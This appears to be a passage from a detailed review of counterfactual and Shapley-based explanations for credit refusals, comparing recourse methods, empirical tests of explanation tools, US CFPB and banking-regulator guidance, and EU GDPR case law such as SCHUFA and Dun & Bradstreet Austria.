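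Shanklin and colleagues show how the Shapley calculation can hide the most important fact in an application. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 units of risk, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 units and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 units each to history and utilisation, so a two-reason notice lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either history or utilisation would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

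Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone does not solve the problem. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two things is wrong, and both are. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would give neither any weight. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes count against the Shapley ranking in some cases, but they propose no rule to replace it.

### The closest applicant whom the model approves

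A counterfactual doesn't need any division of credit. Let x be the applicant's data, f(x) the model's score and c the cut-off. The usual counterfactual is the altered applicant x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ c

where d measures how different the altered applicant is from the real one. If approval requires scoring strictly above a threshold, there is no closest approved applicant, because a smaller change is always available. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool that answers questions about a model's decisions, deals with this by adding a small margin.

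Wachter and colleagues, whose legal argument concerns European data protection law, put the goal and the distance into one expression, which standard optimisation software can handle:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the applicant needs, and the squared term penalizes missing it. The weight λ sets how much that penalty matters compared with staying close to the real applicant. In practice, the software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, checks whether the output is near enough to y′, and raises λ if it isn't.

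The distance d is the sum of the absolute changes in each feature, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person is from the median. Without this division, a change of $1,000 in income would count a thousand times as much as a change of one year in credit history. Adding absolute changes rather than squared ones tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to state in a letter.

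Closeness in this sense has little to do with how easy a change is to make. Suppose the applicant with 180 points could qualify either by cutting utilisation from 60 percent to 30 or by having a credit history of five years instead of two. If the typical deviation is 20 percentage points for utilisation and four years for history, the distances are 1.5 and 0.75. The longer history is the closer counterfactual because three years is a small difference in this population, but the applicant can only get it by waiting.

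A lender could try to make its reasons agree with the counterfactual by using the counterfactual, the nearest approved point, as the baseline. Nair and colleagues include this among their options because it would show applicants the smallest change they need. They describe a common practice of instead using values at or near the best possible, which compares the applicant with a nearly perfect borrower. They also see two difficulties with using the counterfactual. The model's boundary is an estimate that retraining can move, and each applicant would have a different baseline, which a lender may find hard to explain.

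Using the counterfactual as the baseline also creates a legal problem. A feature gets a Shapley value of zero if it has the same value for the applicant and the baseline. If the counterfactual changed only card utilisation, the lender would give that as the only reason and omit the short credit history that dominated the original comparison. The commentary forbids omitting a principal reason, so the lender would have to argue that credit history was not one, which is hard to do given the 35-point shortfall.

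### From altered data to possible actions

Ustun and colleagues turned the search for a counterfactual into a search for an action. If a is a list of changes to the applicant's features, their problem is

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) giving approval and a ∈ A(x)

The set A(x) contains the changes open to this person. It excludes changes to fixed facts such as age, and it can limit other features to changes in one direction or to whole numbers, such as the number of credit cards. Cost replaces distance as the quantity to minimise. One of the paper's cost measures uses the person's percentile in the population before and after the change. It assigns a higher cost to the same percentile gain near the top, on the reasoning that moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile is usually easier than moving from the 90th to the 95th.

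For a linear model, including the usual points table once it is suitably encoded, software can find the easiest set of permitted changes that would lead to approval, or prove that no such set exists. If a search without this guarantee finds no counterfactual, one may still exist.

Cheon and colleagues list several constraints that a lender could write in ordinary language and then convert into equations. A person can't have a savings balance without a savings account. An applicant can't both own and rent their home if the form allows only one answer. A credit history can't become three years longer without the applicant becoming three years older.

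That last example is a causal constraint, because one change brings about another. Karimi and colleagues make causes the centre of the calculation:

minimise cost(A), subject to f(x_A) giving approval and A being feasible

In this version, A is a set of actions and x_A is the data the applicant would have after taking them. To find x_A, the lender uses the applicant's actual data to infer the personal circumstances that its causal model leaves unexplained, applies the actions in the model, and recalculates every feature that depends on them.

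A causal counterfactual can require a smaller change. Suppose the applicant needs 20 more points and can still gain points for income. A pay rise worth 10 points would also let them pay down their cards enough to earn another 10. An ordinary counterfactual about income holds the card balances fixed, so it requires a pay rise worth 20 points. The causal version includes the effect on the cards, so half that pay rise is enough. It can also show when advice would defeat itself, as in the earlier example of clearing cards with a new loan and losing points for the inquiry.

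But the lender needs to know how the features affect one another, which the records behind a scoring model do not establish. They may show that people with higher incomes use less of their card limits, but not whether a particular applicant would use a pay rise to reduce card debt. Ustun's version needs much weaker assumptions, so it is probably more realistic for most lenders, provided they treat its answers as holding only if everything else stays the same.

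### Do the stated reasons include anything that would work?

An explanation can be true and still be poor advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) grades explanations that language models write for denied requests on each quality separately. The grader, also a language model, gives one mark for whether the stated reasons are true and another for whether changing the named facts and nothing else would reverse the denial. The distinction is clearest when several sets of facts are each enough for a denial, as in one of the paper's cases about food assistance. An applicant who fixes one set remains ineligible because of the others.

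The risk grows when the explanation is well written. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* contains a loan refusal that the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from SHAP values.

The letter in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) puts the applicant's estimated risk at 70 percent, against a limit of 25 percent. It lists the length of the loan as the strongest factor, at 48 months compared with about 18 for the average approved applicant. This comparison is accurate, but it does not show that an 18-month loan would bring the risk below 25 percent. Many people would still take it as a suggestion to ask for a shorter loan.

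Cheon and colleagues measure this directly with a responsiveness score. For each feature, they list every value the applicant could reach, along with any knock-on changes to other features, and run the model on each. The score is the share of those values that lead to approval:

μₖ(x) = (number of reachable values of feature k that the model approves) / (number of reachable values of feature k)

In their small example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or none but refuse them with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it. If a notice lists features without amounts, naming the highest-scoring ones gives an applicant who changes one of them at random the best chance of approval.

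The paper applies the score to three public datasets: 5,842 home-equity loan records from the scoring company FICO, 1,000 German credit records, and 120,268 records from the data-science site Kaggle. The table gives percentages of refused applicants. Its last column covers explanations that list the four features with the largest SHAP scores.

| Data and model | No route to approval | One feature is enough | Several features needed | SHAP list has no feature that works alone |
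|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 22 | 41 | 37 | 77 |
| Home equity, XGBoost | 53 | 25 | 22 | 82 |
| German, logistic regression | 7 | 74 | 18 | 100 |
| German, XGBoost | 12 | 68 | 20 | 99 |
| Kaggle, logistic regression | 16 | 72 | 12 | 47 |
| Kaggle, XGBoost | 12 | 76 | 13 | 43 |

The first row repeats the home-equity results described earlier, and the last column again includes people for whom no list could have worked. Among applicants who could have qualified by changing one feature, the SHAP list omitted every such feature for about a quarter in the Kaggle data and 30 percent in the home-equity data with XGBoost. In the German data, it did so for nearly all of these applicants, probably because applicants could change only 9 of the 36 features. Removing the unchangeable features before ranking helped a lot there, but for about half of the applicants who could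 have qualified by changing one feature, the list still included no such feature.

These tests used simplified data in which most features had only a few possible values. With the original, finer-grained Kaggle data, fewer than 7 percent of explanations from SHAP or LIME, another common method, named even one feature where a change in the direction people would expect led to approval and a larger change never reversed the approval. The model would have approved one applicant, whose monthly income was 4,100, only if that income fell by at least 581. Lenders can rule out such results by training the model so that more income never counts against anyone. Nair and colleagues use a neural network restricted in this way in their case study.

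Responsiveness scores are useful for choosing what advice to give, but they are not a substitute for principal reasons. A feature can score highly because almost any change to it would lead to approval, even if it contributed little to the refusal. The scores also don't account for how hard a change is. Because they cover one feature at a time, they don't show when an applicant could qualify only by changing two features together.

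*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration between FinRegLab and Stanford, reports the broadest test of explanation tools for lending. The researchers used a US credit bureau's records for 2009 to 2017 to build models ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. They counted credit-card applicants as rejected if their estimated default risk was above 10 percent. Seven companies then used their own tools to explain the models' decisions on 3,000 rejected applicants, and the researchers also applied some open-source tools.

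One test checked whether other applicants who resembled the rejected person on the named features were also likely to be rejected. Another measured how much the estimated risk fell when the named features were improved, compared with improving random or closely correlated features. Some tools did well on both tests, even with complex models, while others did no better than random choice.

All the successful tools used SHAP and picked the features that raised the estimated risk the most. Tools that used LIME, or picked the largest SHAP values whether they raised or lowered the risk, did poorly on complex models. In the invented case, income makes the largest contribution when measured against all applicants, at 35 points, so a lender that ignored direction would give the applicant's greatest strength as the main reason for refusing them.

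The successful tools also tended to agree, particularly once the researchers grouped related features. A complex model may treat mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate features. Two tools can pick different ones and still produce the same reason on a notice, "mortgage delinquency". This agreement is reassuring about the accuracy of the stated reasons, at least for lenders that choose a good tool.

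The companies did worse when they had to suggest changes that could plausibly get each person approved within a year. With complex models, the suggested changes were often not enough unless they were numerous or impractically large. These models use several hundred features, each with only a small effect, so improving a handful barely changes the estimate. Improving broader groups of related features was a more plausible route to approval, which suggests that "bring all your accounts up to date" may be better advice than a precise target for one account.

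The study probably understates how much advice could help applicants who narrowly missed approval. Its 3,000 people were a random sample of everyone above the 10 percent limit, and some may have been far from approval. The data provider had also hidden the meaning of certain features, which made it harder for the companies to use their knowledge of lending. Even so, passing the tests for reasons clearly does not show that a tool can also produce advice.

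### Applicants with no route to approval

Some applicants can improve their finances without changing the decision. Cheon and colleagues construct a small example that records whether a person is at least 60 years old and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings. In the invented records, younger people with that much in savings mostly repay, and every other group mostly defaults. The most accurate model therefore approves younger savers and refuses everyone else, so an older applicant is refused however much they save. A US lender would have to consider the ban on age discrimination, but another fact that applicants cannot change could have the same effect.

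To prove that an applicant has no way to qualify, the lender has to check every combination of features the applicant could reach. Cheon and colleagues build on a method by Kothari and colleagues that lists all these combinations when the features have a limited number of values. With continuous features, the lender can only take samples. If 500 random changes to a feature all fail, the lender can be 99 percent confident that at most 1 percent of the possible changes would lead to approval. This is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that no change would work.

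The number of refused applicants with no route to approval depends heavily on the model. With the Kaggle data, a logistic regression and a random forest (which averages many decision trees) each refused about 25 percent of applicants, but the logistic regression left 15.6 percent of those it refused with no route and the random forest only 0.2 percent. In the home-equity data, the share with no route was more than twice as high with XGBoost as with logistic regression, though their refusal rates were again almost the same. No type of model was best on all three datasets.

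These figures account only for limits that apply to everybody, such as being unable to get younger. They treat a large increase in income as possible for anyone, so the share of applicants with no practical route would be higher. But the simplified features may exclude some routes that exist in the full data.

For applicants who could not gain approval through any change open to them, Cheon and colleagues suggest that a company could withhold the explanation and alert its developers or a regulator. A US lender can't withhold the reasons, because applicants have a right to them whether or not they can act on them. It could give the reasons and add that no change open to the applicant would currently lead to approval, which might save them from spending money on a second attempt. Before adopting a model, the lender could also find out how many applicants would be in this position. The combinations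 of feature values a person can reach do not depend on the model, so the lender can list them once and test every candidate model on the same list.

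## How have US regulators treated counterfactuals and other AI explanations?

Most of what US regulators have written about AI and refusal notices came from the CFPB between 2020 and early 2025. Its main statements, a blog post and two circulars, don't mention counterfactual explanations. The circulars deal with whether the stated reasons are accurate and specific, and the CFPB expected applicants to work out from those reasons how to improve a future application. It withdrew both circulars in May 2025, but most of the requirements in them are based on older rules that are still in force.

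### The 2020 blog post

The CFPB published a blog post, *Innovation spotlight*, in July 2020 to try to reassure lenders who were unsure how to give reasons for decisions made with a machine-learning model. The agency thought this uncertainty might be slowing the use of AI in lending, which could help people with little or no credit record. By its count, 26 million US consumers had no record at the national credit bureaus, and another 19 million had too little on file for a widely used model to score them.

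The CFPB told lenders that the rules do not require them to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, or how the factor relates to creditworthiness. It suggested that this flexibility could help lenders whose models rely on relationships that applicants would not expect. The CFPB also said that lenders need not choose their reasons from any fixed list.

This would make compliance easier but disadvantage applicants. With models of this kind, they may be unable to guess whether a figure such as card utilisation was too high or too low.

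Later in the post, the CFPB encouraged lenders to do more than the rules require. It hoped they would try interactive features and educational material, tell applicants more about how they make decisions, and test disclosures that went "beyond the four corners of the regulations". An online tool that let refused applicants check whether they would qualify with a lower card balance would fit this description well. The post is probably the closest the CFPB has come to encouraging recourse advice.

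The CFPB also pointed lenders to a policy that legally protected trials of new disclosures. A lender can add advice to a lawful notice without this protection, but would need it to replace the required reasons, for instance by sending the applicant with 180 points only the advice to pay down their cards.

In the post, the CFPB said it wanted such experiments on three subjects. The first was how to choose the principal reasons, since the commentary's two example methods date from 1982. The second was the accuracy of explanation methods, particularly for deep learning. The third was how to word reasons that depend on several pieces of data together. The CFPB said the results might support a change to the regulation or the commentary, but the commentary's example methods have not changed.

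In October 2020 the CFPB held a "tech sprint", a short event at which outside teams built prototypes of electronic refusal notices. The teams could include advice for applicants in their designs, but the prototypes placed no duty on lenders.

The CFPB later added a disclaimer at the top of the blog post, calling it "an incomplete description" of the notice requirements and adding that lenders may not use technology for which they cannot give accurate reasons. The disclaimer leaves in place both kinds of flexibility, which come from the commentary, but corrects the impression that a lender with an opaque model might also get leeway on accuracy.

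### Circular 2022-03 and the problem of approximation

The disclaimer refers readers to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to the circular, a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them, and failing to understand its own model is no defence. A lender may use a complex model only if it can give specific and accurate reasons for the model's decisions.

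The circular does not mention counterfactuals or require advice, but in it the CFPB claims that people who know the reasons "can take steps to try to improve their credit status". This is true for some applicants, but not for the applicant with 180 points, whose notice would not mention card balances. A footnote repeats the commentary's rule that lenders "need not describe how or why" a factor counted. The CFPB thus let lenders leave out much of what applicants would need to take those steps.

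Its first footnote concerns post-hoc explanations, such as those from SHAP. The CFPB warned that these only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". The footnote does not name a test for accuracy, which is a gap because reasonable tests can disagree. But the warning was sensible, since some of the tools that Blattner and colleagues tested did no better than random choice.

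If the footnote were applied to a counterfactual generator, the software that searches for changes that would have led to approval, the output would in one respect be much easier to check than a list of reasons. The lender can run the altered data through the actual model and see whether the result is an approval. Some generators search a simpler approximation of the model, but the lender can still test each result on the real model before sending the letter.

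A lender cannot confirm with a single run of its model that credit history was the applicant's main problem, because the answer depends on which group the lender uses for comparison. A counterfactual is therefore easier for the lender to check, though the law does not require lenders to give one.

The lender would still have some validation to do, and how much depends on what its letter claims:

- "We would have approved you" is a claim about the whole decision. The lender has to include any rules outside the score, such as an automatic refusal for a recent bankruptcy, and any review by a loan officer.
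- "Reduce your card utilisation to 30 percent or less" covers every value from 30 down to zero. One successful run at 30 percent does not show that the model would also approve the applicant at 10.
- "This is the smallest change that would have been enough" requires a search that can prove there is no smaller one. Many generators cannot do this.
- "You can qualify by doing this" also depends on facts about the applicant's life, which no test of the model can supply.

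A lender could pass all these checks and still break the notice rules, because a counterfactual is not a statement of principal reasons. If the lender took its reasons from the features the generator had changed, it would have to validate that step too under the footnote. The circular therefore gives lenders no reason to avoid adding counterfactuals to the notice, but it does not permit them to replace the notice with counterfactuals.

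### Circular 2023-03 and how specific a reason must be

Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit, but many models now use data that the list does not cover. In the second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders not to tick the closest reason on the list if it was not the actual one. They must change the form or write in the real reason, even if it would surprise the applicant.

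The reason must also be specific enough. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender treats profession as a sign of future earnings. If a lender cuts a customer's card limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to name details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit lines over purchases at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

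The circular mentions neither counterfactuals nor any duty to advise, though it repeats that notices help people improve their credit status and correct mistakes. Its examples show that more specific reasons can sometimes serve as advice. A customer who learns that purchases at pawn shops led to the cut knows what to avoid. An applicant refused because of their profession may be unable to do much about it, but it would be worse to tell them only that their projected income is too low. They might then look for overtime, which would not help if the real reason was their profession.

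The circular requires specific reasons but not amounts, so a lender that had written "card utilisation" would not have to add a target level under it.

The CFPB also changed its view of the commentary's "how or why" rule. In 2020 it presented the rule as a convenience for lenders whose models use unexpected relationships. In a footnote to the 2023 circular, it argued that precise reasons may matter even more because lenders don't have to explain why a factor matters. Applicants who aren't told why at least need to know exactly which factor it was. This is the better argument, though it would also support requiring lenders to state whether the factor was too high or too low, which the CFPB did not do.

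The circular also makes it harder to decide how broadly to group related features. Grouping had advantages in the tests by Blattner and colleagues, but "purchasing history" is also such a group. A lender whose model uses several hundred features has to merge some of them to write a readable letter, and the CFPB gave no rule for how much merging is too much. "Mortgage delinquency" seems safe because the features it merges have the same ordinary meaning, but "banking behaviour" would probably not be.

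In January 2025 the CFPB published findings from its examinations of lenders that used advanced credit scoring models. Its examiners had directed lenders to test and validate the methods they used to select the principal reasons. This applied the warning in the 2022 footnote to particular companies, which could no longer assume that a vendor's explanation tool was good enough. The examiners' instruction was about the accuracy of the reasons, and they did not ask lenders to work out what would have led to approval.

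### What the withdrawal changed

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). The list in the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) includes both circulars but not the January 2025 findings or the 2020 blog post.

The CFPB gave three reasons for withdrawing the documents together. It now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. It was cutting its enforcement to what the statutes require, so it had less need for guidance. And it thought no one had a strong claim to rely on documents that were never binding. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it might reissue some of the guidance.

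None of these reasons is an objection to what the circulars said about refusal notices. The CFPB did write that "in many instances" its guidance had conflicted with the statutes, but its two examples concerned fees for account information and advances on wages. The National Consumer Law Center, a US nonprofit, therefore goes slightly too far when it writes, in its library entry for the CFPB notice, that the agency does not question the content of any of the documents.

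The circulars had never been binding law. In the second one, the CFPB described them as general statements of policy, which impose no legal requirements on lenders and give applicants no enforceable rights. The CFPB issued them to tell other enforcers, including state attorneys general and bank regulators, how it read the existing rules. Most of their content therefore comes from those rules.

| Point in the circulars | Support that remains after the withdrawal |
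|---|---|
| The duty to give reasons applies whatever technology the lender uses | The Act and Regulation B, which have no exception for complex models |
| The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored | The commentary |
| Ticking the closest reason on the sample form is not enough | The commentary on the sample forms |
| Lenders must be able to validate post-hoc explanations | No express rule, though accurate reasons are hard to guarantee without some check |
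| "Purchasing history" and "insufficient projected income" can be too vague | No express rule on these phrases, only the Act's word "specific" and court decisions such as Fischl's |

The last two rows show the real losses, which matter most for AI models. A lender could now argue that it owes applicants accurate reasons but has no separate duty to test its explanation tool. This defence would be weak if the reasons turned out to be wrong, but it might work well in practice because applicants cannot easily tell when a plausible reason is inaccurate.

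The CFPB also withdrew a 2022 advisory opinion that lenders owe notices to existing borrowers as well as new applicants. The main support for that position is again outside the withdrawn document, in the regulation's definition of "applicant".

The withdrawal of the circulars is easy to miss. In July 2026 the CFPB's website still displayed the first circular without a withdrawal notice, and the disclaimer on the 2020 blog post refers readers to it. *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026), a guide for lenders that RiskTemplate published eleven months after the withdrawal, states that Circular 2023-03 "still requires" specific and accurate reasons. A lender that followed this advice would not be harmed, because the requirement is real. But a refused applicant who cited the circular in a complaint would be relying on a withdrawn document, when the commentary makes much the same point and is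 still in force.

The CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B appear to leave the duty to give reasons unchanged. They grew out of a November 2025 proposal that did not seek to change the section on notices. It covered three other subjects: whether a neutral lending policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, which statements illegally discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The proposed change on unequal effects could still make notices less useful. An applicant might learn from an accurate notice that the lender had counted something that disadvantages a particular group, but have less chance of challenging it under federal law.

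### Bank examiners and the Federal Reserve

The CFPB has retreated from enforcement, which leaves more of it to other agencies. Banks and credit unions with assets of $10 billion or less already had their own regulators handling enforcement. One of these is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks.

In April 2026 the OCC (2026) and the other federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the harm that can come from relying on a faulty model. The change also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Model risk guidance matters for refusal notices because it covers how banks should validate their models, and a bank could treat the software that generates its reasons for refusal as one of those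 models.

The OCC then issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), in November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC, following a recent executive order, uses "super intelligence" to mean what people usually call artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions along with payments, fraud detection and other ordinary business, and has components on compliance, testing and documentation.

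The framework places no new duties on banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it is a resource for examiners, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks may classify their uses of AI by the possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and how much of the decision they leave to the AI, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. This fits the notice rules reasonably well, because a refusal from a points table affects the applicant as much as one from a neural network.

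Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework later that month. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group said the OCC had not addressed the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that banks would be left to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. The group had also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

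A refused applicant already has a right to specific reasons, so guaranteeing an explanation would partly mean enforcing existing law. But a lender may withhold its reasons until the applicant asks, and it owes none to someone who accepts a counteroffer. A guarantee might close both gaps. Neither the guarantee nor the proposed audits would tell applicants how to qualify, but the audits seem more important because auditors can test whether a lender's reasons are accurate, which an individual applicant can't do.

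*Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, Michelle Bowman, said that AI could expand access to credit and that banks should choose their own best uses for it. In November the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A proxy is a fact that stands in for something the lender is not allowed to consider, such as race.

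PYMNTS adds that a lender that refuses someone over their rental history must identify the company that supplied the record if it came from a consumer report. ECOA requires the lender to give specific reasons wherever the record came from.

A single counterfactual about rent records could also serve two purposes. Suppose a lender wrote, "We would have approved you with twelve months of rent payments on record." The applicant would learn what evidence to collect, and a regulator looking for proxies would learn that rent records had decided the case. Huang and Grote argued that the features useful for challenging a decision are usually ones applicants cannot change. Rent records are at least a partial exception, although a lender worried about the Federal Reserve's warning might prefer not to put such a sentence in writing.

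### State enforcement

State attorneys general can act over inaccurate notices even if the CFPB does not. In July 2025, two months after the withdrawal, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan company Earnest. The state mainly alleged discrimination in Earnest's automated underwriting, but it also alleged that the company had sent refused applicants inaccurate notices.

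Earnest settled, so no court decided how accurate or detailed its reasons had to be. The settlement suggests that the duty survived the withdrawal, but it is weaker evidence of what the duty requires. Applicants themselves can also sue, as Terry Fischl did over his BMW loan, but they first have to suspect that the stated reason is wrong.

Neither route helps someone whose notice is accurate but useless. To make lenders give advice, an attorney general would need a state law that goes further than ECOA.

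## Does the GDPR give a right to a counterfactual explanation?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation when an automated system refuses them credit. In 2025 the EU's highest court suggested that a counterfactual might satisfy this right, but it did not require one. The court saw the explanation mainly as a way to challenge a decision, not to qualify later.

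### The provisions and an early dispute

The relevant provisions appear together in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on credit scoring.

| Provision | What it gives a person | When |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Notice of automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and likely consequences | Without a request, whether the company collects the data from the person or elsewhere |
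| Article 15(1)(h) | The same information | On request, including after a decision |
| Article 22(1) and (2) | Protection from solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents | At all times |
| Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and a right to contest the decision | When the company relies on the contract or consent exception |
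| Recital 71 | "an explanation of the decision reached" | After a solely automated decision |

Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a solely automated decision. If the lender with the points table refuses the applicant with 180 points and nobody meaningfully reviews the case, Article 22 applies.

Of these provisions, only recital 71 contains the word "explanation". Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but impose no duties of their own, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether anyone had a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Sceptics pointed out that the legislators had left explanations out of the safeguards listed in Article 22(3). In addition, companies usually give the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before they make a decision, so it can only describe the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words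 and presumably means the same thing.

The opposing argument was that people can use Article 15 after a refusal, when the company has a decision to explain. Opponents also argued that a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the grounds for it. The CJEU eventually accepted the second argument.

### Counterfactuals as a way around the dispute

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote their 2017 paper during this dispute. They doubted that the GDPR created a binding right to an explanation. They also saw practical obstacles to showing people how a model works. Few people would understand it, and the company might have to reveal trade secrets or other people's data. A counterfactual avoids most of these problems, so they wanted companies to offer one even if the law did not require it.

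Some objections to counterfactuals are especially problematic under the GDPR. A counterfactual leaves out most features, so it does not show whether the company also used data it had no right to use. And if a counterfactual is weak evidence of a mistake, as Freiesleben and colleagues argue, it does little to help people contest a decision, which Article 22(3) is supposed to let them do.

CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on banking law, cites the 2017 paper and calls information about how different data would affect the result "a good method".

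### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies instead of calculating their own, so it was unclear who owed the applicant an explanation. The CJEU addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

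A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and for the erasure of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods. It would not disclose the factors it had used or their weights because it considered them trade secrets, and it said its customers made the actual decisions.

If the court had accepted that last argument, OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained the score because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates it. To close this gap, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself a solely automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The referring German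 court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient.

An agency in this position needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). It usually has no contract with the person it scores, so it must rely on consent or on a national law. The German court seriously doubted whether the German law on scoring was good enough, and the CJEU left that question for the German court to decide, as the law firm Michalsons explains.

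### The refused ten-euro phone contract

The SCHUFA judgment established that a credit agency can owe an explanation, but not what the explanation must contain. The CJEU addressed this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave CK suggested her credit standing was very good. Its only explanation was that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

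CK spent years trying to get a better answer. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic, and in 2019 a federal court found that it had failed to do so. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more. She then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose.

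The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The agency would also have to supply scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had told the truth. An applicant who received all this from the lender in the invented case would have most of the points table and could work out counterfactuals without the lender's help.

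The CJEU instead held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result in their case. The court reasoned that people could not properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Even if the model is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used.

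Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court also said that if the assessment behind CK's refusal differed from the favourable result she had received, the agency would have to explain the difference.

### What paragraph 62 decides

Only one sentence of the judgment, in paragraph 62, supports counterfactuals. For profiling of this kind, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

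The judgment does not require a company to give a counterfactual explanation, and a national court can decide that one is not enough in a particular case. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment does not mention counterfactuals. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) writes that a counterfactual explanation "may be sufficient", and the court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise uses the word "could". *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an academic blog post, overstates the judgment when it includes the effect of different data among the things that a company must explain.

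A company that relied on a counterfactual alone would be taking a risk even without such a decision. In paragraph 61, the court requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the company used. Suppose the lender writes to the applicant with 180 points, "With lower card utilisation, worth 70 points instead of 45, we would have approved you." This is clear and true, but it mentions only one of the four features. Paragraph 62 could mean that the letter is sufficient. It could also mean only that a counterfactual is a suitably clear way to explain a result, and that the lender must still identify the data it used. The second reading fits the rest of the judgment better, so a cautious lender would list all four features too.

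The court's wording is also looser than the definition in the 2017 paper. The "variation" does not have to be the smallest one that would work, or one that the person could bring about. When a credit agency gives the explanation, the "result" may be only a score. "Without this missed payment, your score would have been 12 points higher" seems to fit the court's wording, although the person still wouldn't know whether the lender would have approved them.

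Which counterfactual a company should choose also depends on what the explanation is for. According to paragraph 55, the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a solely automated decision and contest it. The court does not mention helping them to qualify later. If a credit bureau has lost the record of an applicant's oldest account, a counterfactual about credit history gives the applicant a reason to check their file, but one about card utilisation does not. The one about card utilisation is more useful to someone whose file is correct.

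Under the court's reasoning, the lender should probably mention credit history. Even if a later judgment required counterfactual explanations, the lender could comply without telling applicants how to qualify.

The right to an explanation under Article 15 covers only information about "the logic involved" in a decision. One argument for a broader duty is that some language versions of the article, including the French and Dutch, stress that the information must be useful, and a refused applicant would surely find it useful to know how to get the loan. The CJEU noted this emphasis when it compared the versions, and used the comparison to include all relevant information about how a company had reached a result. It did not extend the right to future applications.

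### What happens to trade secrets

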